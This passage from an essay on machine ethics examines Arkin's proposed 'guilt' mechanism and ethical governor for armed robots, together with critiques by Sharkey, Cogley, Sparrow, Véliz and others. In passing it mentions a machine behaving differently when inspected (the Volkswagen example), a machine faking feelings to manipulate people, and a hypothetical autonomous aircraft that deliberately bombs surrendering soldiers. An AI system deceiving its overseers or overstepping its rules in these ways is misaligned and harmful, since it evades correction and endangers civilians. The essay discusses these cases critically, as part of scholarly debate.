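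Mental illness is a less certain cause of misconduct. After adjusting for rank and other differences between soldiers, 48% of those who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported insulting noncombatants, against 27% of the others. But Warner and colleagues found that post-traumatic stress disorder was no longer a significant predictor of misconduct once they accounted for combat experience. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Department of Defense likewise told Congress that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to violations. The department thought it more likely that troops sometimes do things in combat that they later feel guilt or remorse about. If so, the human soldiers with whom Arkin compares his robots already feel guilt, and what matters is whether it changes what they do next, which the survey did not measure.

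Soldiers' behaviour also seems to improve with training, which is much simpler than a robot, although Arkin concludes that normal people can't realistically be expected to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in one American division in Iraq led their subordinates through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed afterwards. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

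The training may not account for all of the improvement. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the second survey took place at least ten months into the deployment. The Mental Health Advisory Team had found that reports of misconduct tend to decline after about the ninth month anyway. Even so, a robot should have to do better than well-trained soldiers, and the 2006 figures describe soldiers before this training existed.

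Another problem is that the survey documents human failings in a kind of war from which Arkin would exclude his robots. The Department of Defense attributed part of the troops' difficulty in Iraq to fighters who mixed with the civilian population. In the interview with Weng, Arkin said he would restrict his robots to narrow tasks in high-intensity combat or wars between states, and would keep them out of modern counter-insurgency. Soldiers may behave just as badly in wars between states, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

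The survey more directly supports a different proposal of Arkin's, which requires neither an armed robot nor a guilt variable. He suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for violations and report them, and that their presence alone might discourage some. Fewer than half of the troops said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour, so an impartial robot could report violations that soldiers would not.

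### Cogley's argument from blame

More than a quarter of the troops had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do. A robot that follows a fixed list of rules would face such situations too, and the philosopher Zac Cogley bases an argument for guilt on this problem. He calls it the Design Argument in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, and credits its main line of reasoning to the psychologist Bertram Malle.

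Cogley begins with self-checkout machines in a grocery shop. Buying groceries is one of the simplest things people do together, yet a member of staff still has to stand by for unusual cases. War is far less predictable. A robot that has to work among people, and tell enemies from friends and fighters from civilians, must be able to learn from experience. People learn how to behave in new situations largely from others' criticism and the threat of rejection, so a useful robot must be able to understand blame and respond to it. Since it is bound to make mistakes, it also needs an internal state that makes it revise its picture of the world afterwards. Cogley calls that state "machine guilt".

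He sets three conditions for it:

- The robot can represent that it did the wrong thing within its area of work.
- It can represent how serious the wrong was.
- These representations cause it to revise its assessment of which actions are right or wrong.

The conditions do not include pain, although human guilt is unpleasant. Cogley treats guilt as at least partly a way of correcting errors. Other people's blame produces the feeling, which leads a person to see the situation differently next time. An engineer can connect the blame to the revision directly, without the feeling. Cogley adds that even people can sense pain without finding it unpleasant, so a machine should be able to register damage or error without suffering. He does not mind if someone refuses to call the result guilt. Leaving out pain also matters to his wider argument that people could have reasons to punish such robots,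 because an army may send a machine that cannot suffer into danger without wronging it.

Cogley concedes that robots of this kind are a long way off. To show that they are possible, he points to AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human, and to Noah Goodall's proposal for self-driving cars. Goodall would train a neural network on recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses, with people scoring each outcome as morally better or worse. Cogley would do the same with battlefield recordings. He also cites Arkin's software as a rudimentary first example.

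Arkin's adaptor only partly fits Cogley's definition. It registers unexpected harm and assigns it a number, but it does not change how the robot judges the next attack. The adaptor has functional guilt in a broad sense, because a state that represents the harm changes later behaviour, but it does not meet Cogley's third condition. After-action reflection, which Arkin's group did not build, would come closer to meeting it.

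The gap is partly deliberate. Arkin told Weng that his group had largely kept machine learning out of the military design because they feared a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. A robot that learns during a battle may indeed learn the wrong lesson, for example that men near a certain kind of truck are always fighters. Cogley, by contrast, thinks it would be wrong to send a robot among innocent people if it could not update its judgments after an error. Such a robot will carry the same error into every later strike.

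Cogley's shop example also suggests an alternative to building machines that respond to blame. Shops gave the checkout machine a narrow job and kept a person nearby to handle unusual customers. Arkin's preference for narrow missions follows the same logic. The Design Argument is therefore convincing for a robot that must handle open-ended situations without help, but it doesn't show that anyone should give a weapon that role.

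### Emotion and inner restraint

Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, early writers on machine ethics, raised the broader possibility that ethical conduct requires emotion as well as reasoning. Emotions help people notice what matters in a situation, such as the fear on a stranger's face, before they apply any principle. If a robot needs something with the same function, Arkin's proposal to leave out fear and anger is not a reason to leave out emotion entirely.

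Arkin's design is consistent with this, because it imitates only some emotions. But compassion or empathy would fit Allen, Wallach and Smit's argument better than guilt. The kind of sensitivity they had in mind is most useful before an attack, and the guilt variable changes only afterwards.

Another argument for a conscience is that it could restrain a robot when nobody is watching. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes the human conscience as an internal restraint on antisocial behaviour, which evolved because it kept people away from acts that others would punish. It also works where punishment is unlikely, as when someone returns money that its owner has not missed. A machine that passes an inspection may behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. A restraint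 built into the machine would be present wherever the machine operates. In one version, a separate module checks each action an AI system is considering and removes the unacceptable ones, whether or not a person is supervising.

This is a good argument for a check before the act, like Arkin's governor, provided the rest of the system cannot bypass it. It gives little support to the guilt response in his adaptor, the part of the design that depends most on someone else being there to observe what happened. In the helicopter simulation, the guilt response relied on ground forces to find the bodies.

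### Guilt or a fault counter

None of these arguments yet shows that a robot needs guilt in particular. The helicopter could instead carry a simple fault counter that added one whenever a strike did more harm than forecast and locked every weapon when it reached two. The counter would disarm the helicopter after repeated errors, as Arkin wants, but nobody would call it a conscience. The case for a guilt mechanism therefore has to show that it would do something more than such a counter.

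Arkin's adaptor can weight faults by severity, whereas the counter treats a cracked wall and seven deaths as one fault each. This is a clear improvement, even if the demonstration's weights made the number of deaths count for surprisingly little. But severity alone does not turn a counter into guilt. The adaptor works much like the penalty points that many countries put on a driver's record, with more points for worse offences and a suspended licence when the total gets too high.

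Linking guilt to a specific act, which helps to separate guilt from shame in people, would add more because it could make the robot careful about one kind of attack without making it useless for everything else. Arkin's phrase "under similar circumstances" requires such a link, since the robot would need a record of the circumstances. The adaptor keeps only a total. After the first strike, it would block the helicopter from dropping a bomb on a tank in an empty desert but still let it fire missiles beside another occupied building. A mechanism that met Cogley's third condition could instead have changed the estimate for buildings.

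Critics can tell a robot what its sensors missed, as the ground forces did. The adaptor accepts criticism from an operator but converts it into an amount of guilt, which is close to adding a complaint button to a fault counter. Cogley has something more demanding in mind. If an officer tells the robot, "There were families in that house," the useful information is what the robot failed to notice, and a number cannot convey that. To use it, the robot would have to understand the sentence and revise its judgment, which a fault counter cannot do.

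Finally, guilt tends to prompt people to repair harm by apologizing and helping. Cogley imagines that a robot might tell its critics it was changing its ways, which resembles admitting fault, but his three conditions do not require it to do anything for the victims. Arkin's adaptor does nothing for them either. Even without feelings, a robot could send the position of the wounded to medics, keep watch over the area while help arrived, or preserve its recordings so that a family could claim compensation. An engineer interested only in preventing the next error would have no reason to include these functions, because helping the victims of one strike does not make the next one more accurate.

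## Noel Sharkey's case against

Noel Sharkey compares the guilt variable to a thermostat. Each cuts something off when a number passes a limit, and in his view neither is ethical. He made this case in his 2012 article, which uses Arkin's artificial conscience as its main example of misleading language about robots.

Sharkey makes four arguments that readers often conflate. He objects to applying words such as "guilt" and "humane" to robots. He also argues that the software depends on perception systems that nobody has built, and that a machine cannot decide whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it will cause. He holds that the people who install and use a device make the moral decisions, not the device.

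Sharkey's objection to Arkin's wording counts only against the mechanism's name, since an engineer could change every label without changing the code. His objections about perception and proportionality are more serious because they would still apply if the guilt variable had a plainer name.

### Wishful names

Sharkey starts from a warning by Drew McDermott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Yale. McDermott worried that researchers misled other people, and above all themselves, by the names they gave parts of their programs. A programmer might call a routine UNDERSTAND and come to believe that the program understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code does. He suggested renaming the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood.

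Sharkey adds that these words work like Trojan horses. Someone who accepts that a robot can be "humane" will tend to accept that it can also be kind and merciful, although nothing in the program corresponds to either. He also points out that Arkin writes of robots performing more ethically than soldiers, rather than of people using robots more ethically.

People are easy to mislead in this way. In the mid-1990s, the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel stopped the test because he felt it was inhumane. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command told the New York Times that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't care if the soldier next to them has been shot. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine.

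Some of the misleading language is subtler. Sharkey criticises a paper by Gary Marchant, Arkin and others for saying that robots "can be designed without emotions that cloud their judgment", as if a robot would have such emotions unless someone left them out. Arkin used almost the same words in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), he referred instead to the absence of emotions, "which can cloud human judgment". This version is better because it attributes the clouded judgment to people.

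Sharkey's main example is guilt. He thinks guilt requires, at a minimum, that someone is aware of their obligations and can bear responsibility for what they do. The robot has a number that rises until its weapons stop working. He suggests that "weapons disabler" would describe this accurately, without the "Dostoevskian baggage" of the word "guilt".

McDermott's renaming test separates the claims that depend on the emotional words from those that don't. It is applied here to four claims that Arkin has made, alone or with colleagues.

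| Original claim | Reworded claim | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops firing when its guilt passes the maximum | The robot stops firing when its weapons disabler passes the maximum | The whole claim |
| Guilt results in constructive change | A weapons disabler results in constructive change | A claim without evidence, since the research was about people |
| Robots can be more humane than soldiers | Robots can harm fewer civilians than soldiers do | A prediction that experience could confirm or refute |
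| The robot exhibits compassion | The robot obeys rules that protect civilians | Obedience, if the software works |

Arkin and colleagues partly anticipated this criticism in their footnote disclaiming any inner sense of guilt. The footnote shows that they were not misleading themselves, which was half of McDermott's worry, but it did less to keep others from being misled, as the press coverage of "guilty robots" showed.

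The footnote also fits awkwardly with the rest of their paper. Arkin and colleagues introduce the adaptor by saying that a truly ethical agent may require emotions at some level. If they mean felt emotions, their robot has none, and the adaptor does not bring it closer to being truly ethical. If they mean only that the robot needs a state that serves some of the functions of guilt, the claim is consistent, but "weapons disabler" would describe that state just as well.

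The best defence of the name "guilt" is that it can guide research by describing what engineers hope to build. An engineer working on a routine called G0034 would have no reason to ask whether it should learn from a particular mistake or help the victims, but an engineer trying to model guilt would. This defence is reasonable in a laboratory, where Sharkey agrees that such talk can be harmless. He worries about lawmakers and generals, who may not read the caveats attached to the name.

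Sharkey views the mechanism more favourably than its name. In *Killing Made Easy*, he writes that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints to armed robots to reduce civilian casualties. He thinks the work might progress more clearly if Arkin described it that way. Someone could therefore accept all his criticism of the language and still want the weapons lock.

### Compassion and the refrigerator

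The software built by Arkin and colleagues does not model compassion, but they contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", even for the environment. Sharkey replies that this is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

Comparing the governor to a refrigerator is slightly unfair, because a refrigerator treats everyone alike, whereas the governor permits or blocks an attack depending on who would be hurt. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is a closer comparison, but few people would call its brakes compassionate either. Any compassion involved belongs to the people who wanted pedestrians to be safe.

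Compassion can also lead people to hold back when no rule requires it. In *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, an interview he gave before the 2012 article, Sharkey mentions reports of troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets out of respect. Arkin's simulated drone also spared enemy fighters at a funeral, but only because of the rule protecting cultural property. If those fighters had been carrying the coffin along an open road in the permitted zone, that rule would not have applied, and the governor would have gone on to check its orders and the likely harm to civilians.

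A programmer could add a rule about coffins, but Sharkey worries that there are very many such exceptions, possibly infinitely many, so nobody could list them all in advance.

This is a good argument against calling the robot compassionate. It is weaker against Arkin's main claim that a robot could obey the law more reliably than soldiers do. The law may well permit an attack on fighters carrying a coffin, so a robot that attacked them could be both lawful and merciless. Arkin accepts a limit of this kind when he writes that a robot does not need a human's full moral faculties to follow the laws of war better than people do. But if robots replaced the soldiers who took off their helmets, some restraint that the law never required would be lost.

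### The missing senses

Sharkey calls Arkin's software a "back-end system", meaning that it relies on other systems for its information. The governor can apply a rule about hospitals, but another system has to recognise the hospital. Sharkey writes that the software by itself cannot distinguish between a baby and a wounded soldier, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

Sharkey was responding to the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban and cited Arkin's work as an ambitious effort to program distinction and proportionality. Sharkey objects that Arkin discussed both principles but was not doing research on either. He is right about distinction, because Arkin and colleagues state that their research assumes targets have been accurately identified. But he overstates his case on proportionality, since Arkin's prototype did search for the weapon and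 firing position that would do the least harm.

Sharkey also says that the software has no inference engine, a component that draws conclusions from facts and rules. This is inaccurate, because the governor that Arkin and colleagues built does draw conclusions this way. But it cannot do the common-sense reasoning Sharkey has in mind, such as looking at a crowd and working out that the people are mourning.

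In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey illustrates the problem with an example from The Economist. A Predator drone is about to attack a car full of terrorists when the car starts to overtake a school bus, so the drone waits until the bus is out of danger. The rule for this case is easy to write, but it is hard to know that the bus is full of schoolchildren and not guards. Sharkey admits that Arkin had not listed this among his robots' tasks, but an armed robot on a public road would face such cases.

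Even with better cameras, a program would need a definition of a civilian, and the two legal texts Sharkey cites give a programmer little help in writing one. He points out that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, while the 1977 protocol to the conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

The 1977 protocol does contain one instruction that suits a computer, which is to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Sharkey quotes it in *Killing Made Easy* but does not discuss it. Similarly, the governor in Arkin's design permits an attack only when the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Arkin and colleagues add that a robot that lacks this certainty could manoeuvre for a better view instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". These precautions help if the software reports low certainty whenever it should. If it classifies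 a farmer's hoe as a rifle with high certainty, the default does not protect the farmer.

Arkin replies that robots will gain the perception they lack. He calls his prototype "baby-steps" and sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that outperform people morally. He points out that calling such systems impossible does not make them so, and cites supersonic aircraft, space stations and submarines as engineering achievements. These examples are a fair warning against dogmatic scepticism, but they do not show that this problem can be solved. In the interview, Sharkey said that he and Arkin had bet a pint of beer on whether the technology for discriminating between targets would be in operation within twenty-five years, and that bet is still open.

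A mechanism can depend on other systems without being defective. Anti-lock brakes, for example, depend on wheel-speed sensors and work because those sensors are reliable. The governor guarantees only that, if its information is correct, the robot will not carry out an attack that its rules forbid. That guarantee is of little use for a robot that cannot reliably recognise civilians. Sharkey's argument therefore shows that the governor does not justify deploying such a robot, but the argument would no longer hold if the robot's perception improved enough.

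### Whether the robot can judge itself

The guilt response can also fail because of errors in perception. Suppose the robot mistakes two farmers for fighters and kills them. It predicted no civilian deaths, and if it makes the same mistake when it examines the bodies, it also finds none. The harm it finds matches the harm it predicted, so the guilt variable does not change.

Sharkey writes that the robot relies on human input to register violations, which would make the guilt variable little more than a way for people to switch off its weapons. This misdescribes the design, because the robot also assesses the damage itself.

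Sharkey's description fits the demonstration better, since about two-thirds of the helicopter's guilt after the first strike came from the ground forces' report. Arkin and colleagues also say that robots would assess themselves only if their perception becomes good enough for the task. The design allows a robot to judge itself, but the published example does not show one that could have done so without people.

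### Which weapon to use, and whether to attack

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon so that an attack does less harm to civilians. The US military already had software for this, which it called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

In Sharkey's example of the strike near a school, software that finds a bomb that will kill 50 children instead of 200 solves only the easy problem. The hard problem involves weighing the deaths against the military advantage and considering whether the strike might damage the military's own aims by turning the local population against it. Sharkey regards this as a qualitative and subjective decision that a responsible human commander must make.

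In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey argues that the value of a target should depend on the probability that the target is there. Suppose a commander would accept ten civilian deaths to kill a particular enemy leader, but is only 50% sure that the leader is in the house. A simple calculation would halve the limit to five. A computer can do that calculation, but neither the law nor the robot's sensors can supply the initial limit of ten.

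Arkin's governor does somewhat more than solve the easy problem, because it can block an attack altogether. But people assign each target a level of military necessity and decide how much damage each level allows. They therefore solve the hard problem before the mission, and the machine applies their answer.

This partly answers Sharkey, since a human does make the judgment, but without seeing the situation. Suppose an officer assigns enemy convoys level 3 in the morning, which permits medium collateral damage in the prototype. At noon, a convoy stops beside a crowded market. The governor would search for a way to attack within that limit. An officer who could see the market might decide to delay the attack by an hour, but the design does not require anyone to reconsider.

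One of Sharkey's own examples supports fixed limits. In the interview, he describes a drone strike on a village that killed several children. According to a newspaper report, senior US military officials had known of the risk and thought the target, an al-Qaeda leader, justified it. DNA tests later showed that the man had not been there. Sharkey asks what the commander would have done if told that American schoolchildren might be visiting the village. The question exposes a bias many people would share. A table that counted civilians without regard to nationality would set the same limit in both cases, although it might be a bad limit.

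The hard problem rules out any claim that the governor itself can judge proportionality, but the governor could still serve as an additional limit on attacks that a person has considered one by one. However, having a person approve each attack removes much of the autonomy that made the governor seem necessary.

The guilt variable does not help with the hard problem of choosing the limit. If fifty children die at the school as forecast, no guilt accrues, so the mechanism gives no sign that the people who set the limit chose badly.

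### Who does the moral work

Sharkey uses the example of a thermostat to show where morality enters the use of a machine. The owner of a care home turns down the heating in winter to save money, and elderly residents develop hypothermia. The law then requires the owner to install a thermostat permanently fixed at a safe setting. Sharkey asks whether anyone would call the thermostat ethical, or say that it was behaving unethically if someone changed the setting. The device only carries out a moral decision made by the people who required it.

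Sharkey uses this to illustrate a distinction that other writers on robot ethics had drawn. *Functional morality* assumes that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. *Operational morality* concerns the ethical conduct of the people who commission, deploy and handle robots. Sharkey quotes a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, discussed Arkin's work. The board warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing good rules of engagement.

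The thermostat comparison is partly accurate, since a thermostat and the guilt mechanism both check a number against a limit that people have chosen. But it is misleading because a thermostat turns the heating on again when the room cools, while the guilt variable stays high and the weapons stay locked until people intervene. The mechanism is more like a circuit breaker, which cuts the power after a fault and stays off until someone resets it.

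Arkin agrees with Sharkey that a human must always bear responsibility for the use of these systems. He writes that they have no moral agency, and in his chapter for UNODA he says they are unlikely to become moral agents any time soon. He uses "ethical" in a less demanding sense. In an interview with Weng published by Robohub, he defined an ethical robot as one that can comply with human ethical and social norms. By that definition, the thermostat in the care home might qualify. But Arkin added that such a robot should adhere to the same principles as an ethical person, which brings back the ambiguity that Sharkey dislikes.

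The disagreement here is mostly about terminology, since the thermostat's lack of morality doesn't make it less useful. The care home story even gives Arkin some support, because the law imposed the thermostat on an owner who could not be trusted to keep people warm. Arkin argues for the governor in much the same way, citing soldiers' record of breaking the laws of war.

The Defense Science Board gives a more practical warning, that officers may put less effort into their orders if they believe the robot will take care of the ethics. Parts of Arkin's design work against this, especially the responsibility advisor, which makes an operator read and accept each obligation before a mission. That component supports the operator's morality rather than replacing it, and it is the part of the design that is easiest to describe without the language of conscience.

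### Safe machines or moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) later extended Sharkey's argument from armed robots to machines in general. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they examine and reject six reasons for building robots that can reason morally without immediate human input. One reason is that such reasoning would prevent harm. They reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting where people use them. For example, lawn mowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres.

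van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally important situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people needs training so that it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, looks for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to the operator. Lives depend on the call, but the operator still makes the decision. They borrow Sharkey's image of the Trojan horse for the word "moral", and propose calling such machines "safe robots".

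Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that the choice between safe and moral machines is a false dichotomy. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But they describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- A machine could prevent harm by acting, for example by rescuing someone who has fallen into a river.
- A machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone.
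- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient chooses not to take medication.

They argue that in such cases a machine needs to represent moral considerations explicitly if a human cannot make the judgment or would be too slow.

Weapons are a particularly difficult case for the view that safety is enough. The guard on a lawn mower protects everybody's feet, but a weapon is supposed to harm some people and not others. A safety feature for a weapon therefore has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a permissible number of deaths from an excessive one. Even if an engineer called the governor a safety feature, its rules would contain moral and legal judgments that a blade guard does not need.

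Formosa and Ryan count Arkin's governor as an early and very limited moral agent, one that represents ethical rules explicitly but only for war. They say the adaptor can update the robot's constraints based on results. This overstates what the prototype could do, since it could lock weapons but lacked the after-action review. The lock is closer to another of their examples, a kettle with a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it draws too much current. They classify the kettle as safe by design, not as a machine that makes moral judgments.

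Formosa and Ryan's reply therefore defends the governor better than it defends the guilt variable. They also say that the concerns about military robots are reasons to ban the robots outright or to think very carefully before deploying them, and that people may want to keep a human involved in decisions to kill.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the idea that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, and mention Arkin as an example. They argue that nobody could call a machine better without a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers do not agree on one. This has little force against Arkin, who measures his robots against the laws of war. States have already agreed on many of those laws, even if soldiers and lawyers dispute how to apply them. Arkin's own chapter for UNODA identifies the more relevant difficulty: ethical rules are usually abstract, their conditions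 are imprecise, and they often conflict in particular situations.

### Better training for soldiers

Sharkey argues that soldiers' misconduct does not show that a robot would behave better, because the comparison also needs evidence about the robot. He would spend money on research into where and when soldiers' moral reasoning fails, not on what he calls technological "hopeware". He would then give soldiers better ethical training, monitor them more closely and make them more accountable.

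Arkin answers that war crimes have persisted despite legislation and advances in training, and that being human is itself "the weakest point in the kill chain". He is right that training has not eliminated atrocities, but Sharkey only needs to show that it can reduce them. The brigade in Iraq reported less misconduct after a short course, which is some evidence for this, though imperfect. Nobody has comparable field evidence for the ethical governor or the guilt variable.

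The two approaches are compatible. Formosa and Ryan make this point about spending on moral machines in general, and it applies to Arkin's Army grant, which was too small to have transformed the training of American troops. Arkin's proposal that robots watch for violations and report them also resembles the closer monitoring that Sharkey wants.

However, training soldiers does nothing about weapons that already select their own targets, such as the Harpy. Sharkey would rather ban such weapons than equip them with a conscience. But in the interview, he conceded that if autonomous armed robots are inevitable, work like Arkin's will be needed, even though he expected the governor to raise more problems than it solved.

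## The objection that a machine cannot be guilty

Philosophers have worked out Sharkey's objection to the word "guilt" in more detail, arguing that a machine cannot feel remorse, make moral judgments, or answer for what it did.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company can pay for an oil spill without feeling anything, and a four-year-old can feel terrible about breaking a window without owing anyone money for it.

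Arkin accepts that his robot feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a mechanism without feeling or moral judgment would behave worse and whether it would leave victims with nobody to hold to account.

### Remorse and the filing cabinet

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has argued for two decades that machines cannot feel remorse. In *The Turing Triage Test*, he imagines a hospital that has lost most of its power, where a doctor must choose between keeping a patient alive and powering an intelligent computer that pleads for its existence. Sparrow proposes that the computer would have the moral standing of a person if this choice were as hard as a choice between two patients. He thinks the choice would be easier, because nobody could seriously be haunted for years by having switched off a machine.

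His argument depends on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's account of remorse as a response to the particular person one has wronged, and not just to having broken a rule. Someone who feels remorse may see the victim's face in dreams or keep remembering the victim's voice. In the helicopter's calculation, by contrast, each dead noncombatant directly adds 0.75 points to Arkin's guilt variable, whoever they were, and the running total records nothing about them.

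Sparrow also doubts that anyone could know that a machine felt something. He describes a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in small lights. An engineer explains which pattern of lights means that it is in pain and which means that it is happy, and people start treating it accordingly. Then she comes back and says that she was reading the wrong manual. After that, nobody can be sure that the new manual is right, or that the machine isn't manipulating them. Sparrow argues that this general doubt doesn't arise about other people, because we simply see their pain in their faces and bodies. Giving a robot a lifelike face wouldn't remove the doubt, because someone designed the face.

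Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that a machine's remorse would make sense to us only if we could imagine guilt blighting its life, or forgiveness transforming it, and could tell its real remorse from a pretence. Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine that meets these conditions, and suspects that if one did, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

One reply is that people also judge each other's remorse by appearances. A judge hearing a defendant's apology has only words, tone and posture to go on, and defendants sometimes fool judges. Sparrow still has a point about design, since a company might give a robot a sorrowful face just because customers like it. That is a good reason to distrust a robot's displays of remorse, but it doesn't prove that no machine could feel remorse.

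His doubt also doesn't apply to functional guilt, because an engineer can read the value 57.75 in the helicopter's memory and check that the bombs are locked, without interpreting any lights.

### What the feeling would change

In *Moral zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses zombies, imaginary creatures from the philosophy of mind that are physically identical to people and behave like them but have no experiences. She argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. For a machine that feels nothing, "values" can only be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. Arkin's weights of 1, 25 and 50 fit this description.

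By definition, though, a complete zombie would feel no remorse but would act exactly as a remorseful person does. It would apologise, help the people it had hurt and take more care next time. The objection to it can therefore only be about what it deserves or what we should call it.

Véliz objects on more practical grounds that engineers may never build such a complete equivalent. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to avoid making people suffer and tells it not to make anyone frown or cry. The robot will refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but the robot is still avoiding frowns and tears rather than suffering, and it will go wrong again in the next case nobody foresaw.

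Arkin's guilt variable can also miss serious harm because it counts only the kinds of damage included in its formula. Suppose a strike kills no civilians and damages no buildings but wipes out the goats that a village depends on for food. The formula has no term for livestock, so the guilt total doesn't change. A person who has been hungry would see the harm at once, but a machine with a better model of what villagers need could also recognise it without ever having been hungry. A guilt mechanism therefore needs a broad understanding of harm, but this example doesn't settle whether only a creature with feelings could have that understanding.

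Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Some have high IQs and can discuss moral arguments, yet they show no remorse or sympathy. The comparison doesn't work well for Arkin's helicopter, because a psychopath may know a rule and ignore it because he doesn't care, but the helicopter cannot drop a locked bomb. The comparison is more worrying for a machine that learns its own priorities, because nothing guarantees that it will give a rule any weight.

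Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and that people can only program it one way or another. This was a fair description of most software at the time, but language models now often change a plan when a user explains in plain words why it would hurt someone. Véliz could answer that the reason still doesn't matter to the model. She may be right about the model's inner life, but the changed plan still makes the person who would have been hurt safer.

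One practical advantage of painful guilt is that other people can't easily switch it off. A soldier may still feel guilty after a commander has told him to forget it, whereas the helicopter's guilt lasts only as long as its operators allow. This is a reason to make the lock hard to override, as Arkin's group did, but not to make the helicopter feel pain.

### Acting for the right reasons

The best-known defence of the second claim, that machines cannot judge morally, is *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015). The paper bases the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons on two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules for a computer to follow. The other is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

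They illustrate the second objection with a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy mostly belongs to an ethnic group he wants to kill. He attacks only lawful targets and obeys every rule, but something still seems wrong with sending him to fight. A robot wouldn't hate anyone, but it wouldn't kill for good reasons either.

Our discomfort with the racist probably comes partly from the risk that he will stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching. The rest comes from his contempt for the people he kills, and a robot has no contempt. In this respect it resembles an artillery shell, which nobody criticises for lacking good reasons. Unlike a shell, a robot selects its target, but in Arkin's design people write the rules and approve the orders that govern its choice, so their reasons are the ones to examine.

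The objection about rules is more serious because, if it is right, machines would make actual mistakes. Cogley, whose essay in The Gradient defends machine guilt, replies that this objection relies on an outdated picture of AI. A chess program that learns from experience can become sensitive to its king's safety without anyone writing a rule about it, and he expects a machine could learn moral considerations in the same way. The people who train it will sometimes disagree, and Cogley thinks a machine that was uncertain in those cases would accurately reflect human ambivalence.

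Progress in language models has made Cogley's reply easier to believe. But the reply applies to learning machines, not to Arkin's governor, which consists of written rules. If a machine is unsure whether an attack is right, that is a reason for it to hold fire and ask someone.

Sparrow's 2021 paper argues that even a machine trained on the best ethical advice would fall short. In his example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment, he will probably live for about ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who sensibly uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and argues that Adam has been shallow about something that required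 serious thought. The decision also remains Adam's own, and if he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for the app's reasoning.

The story is a persuasive warning to people who delegate. A commander who bombs a house because the governor permitted it is in much the same position as Adam and can't pass the decision to the software. But a rule against bombing hospitals still saves patients, and Sparrow himself accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences.

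In a talk summarized in the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, the philosopher George Lucas answered the title question with a definite "no". Lucas, who taught at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, thought it better to ask whether engineers could design a robot that complied with the laws of war and the demands of morality. His answer to that question was "maybe".

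Lucas's example was a robotic submarine that is gathering intelligence when it meets warships that might attack it. A human commander would often have to contact superiors before using force, and he expected a robot would have to do the same. He thought robots would be suitable for simple jobs such as guarding areas closed to people, but he ruled out ground fighting of the kind then taking place in Afghanistan. If robots ever became better than people at the moral and legal side of war, he thought we should probably use them.

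Lucas's "maybe" is the more useful answer for deciding about a weapon, because observers can check whether a robot complies with a rule, but nobody knows how to check whether it does so for the right reasons.

### The surrendering soldiers

The third claim, that a machine cannot answer for what it did, has the most practical weight. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks what should happen after an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft acted for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed, not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

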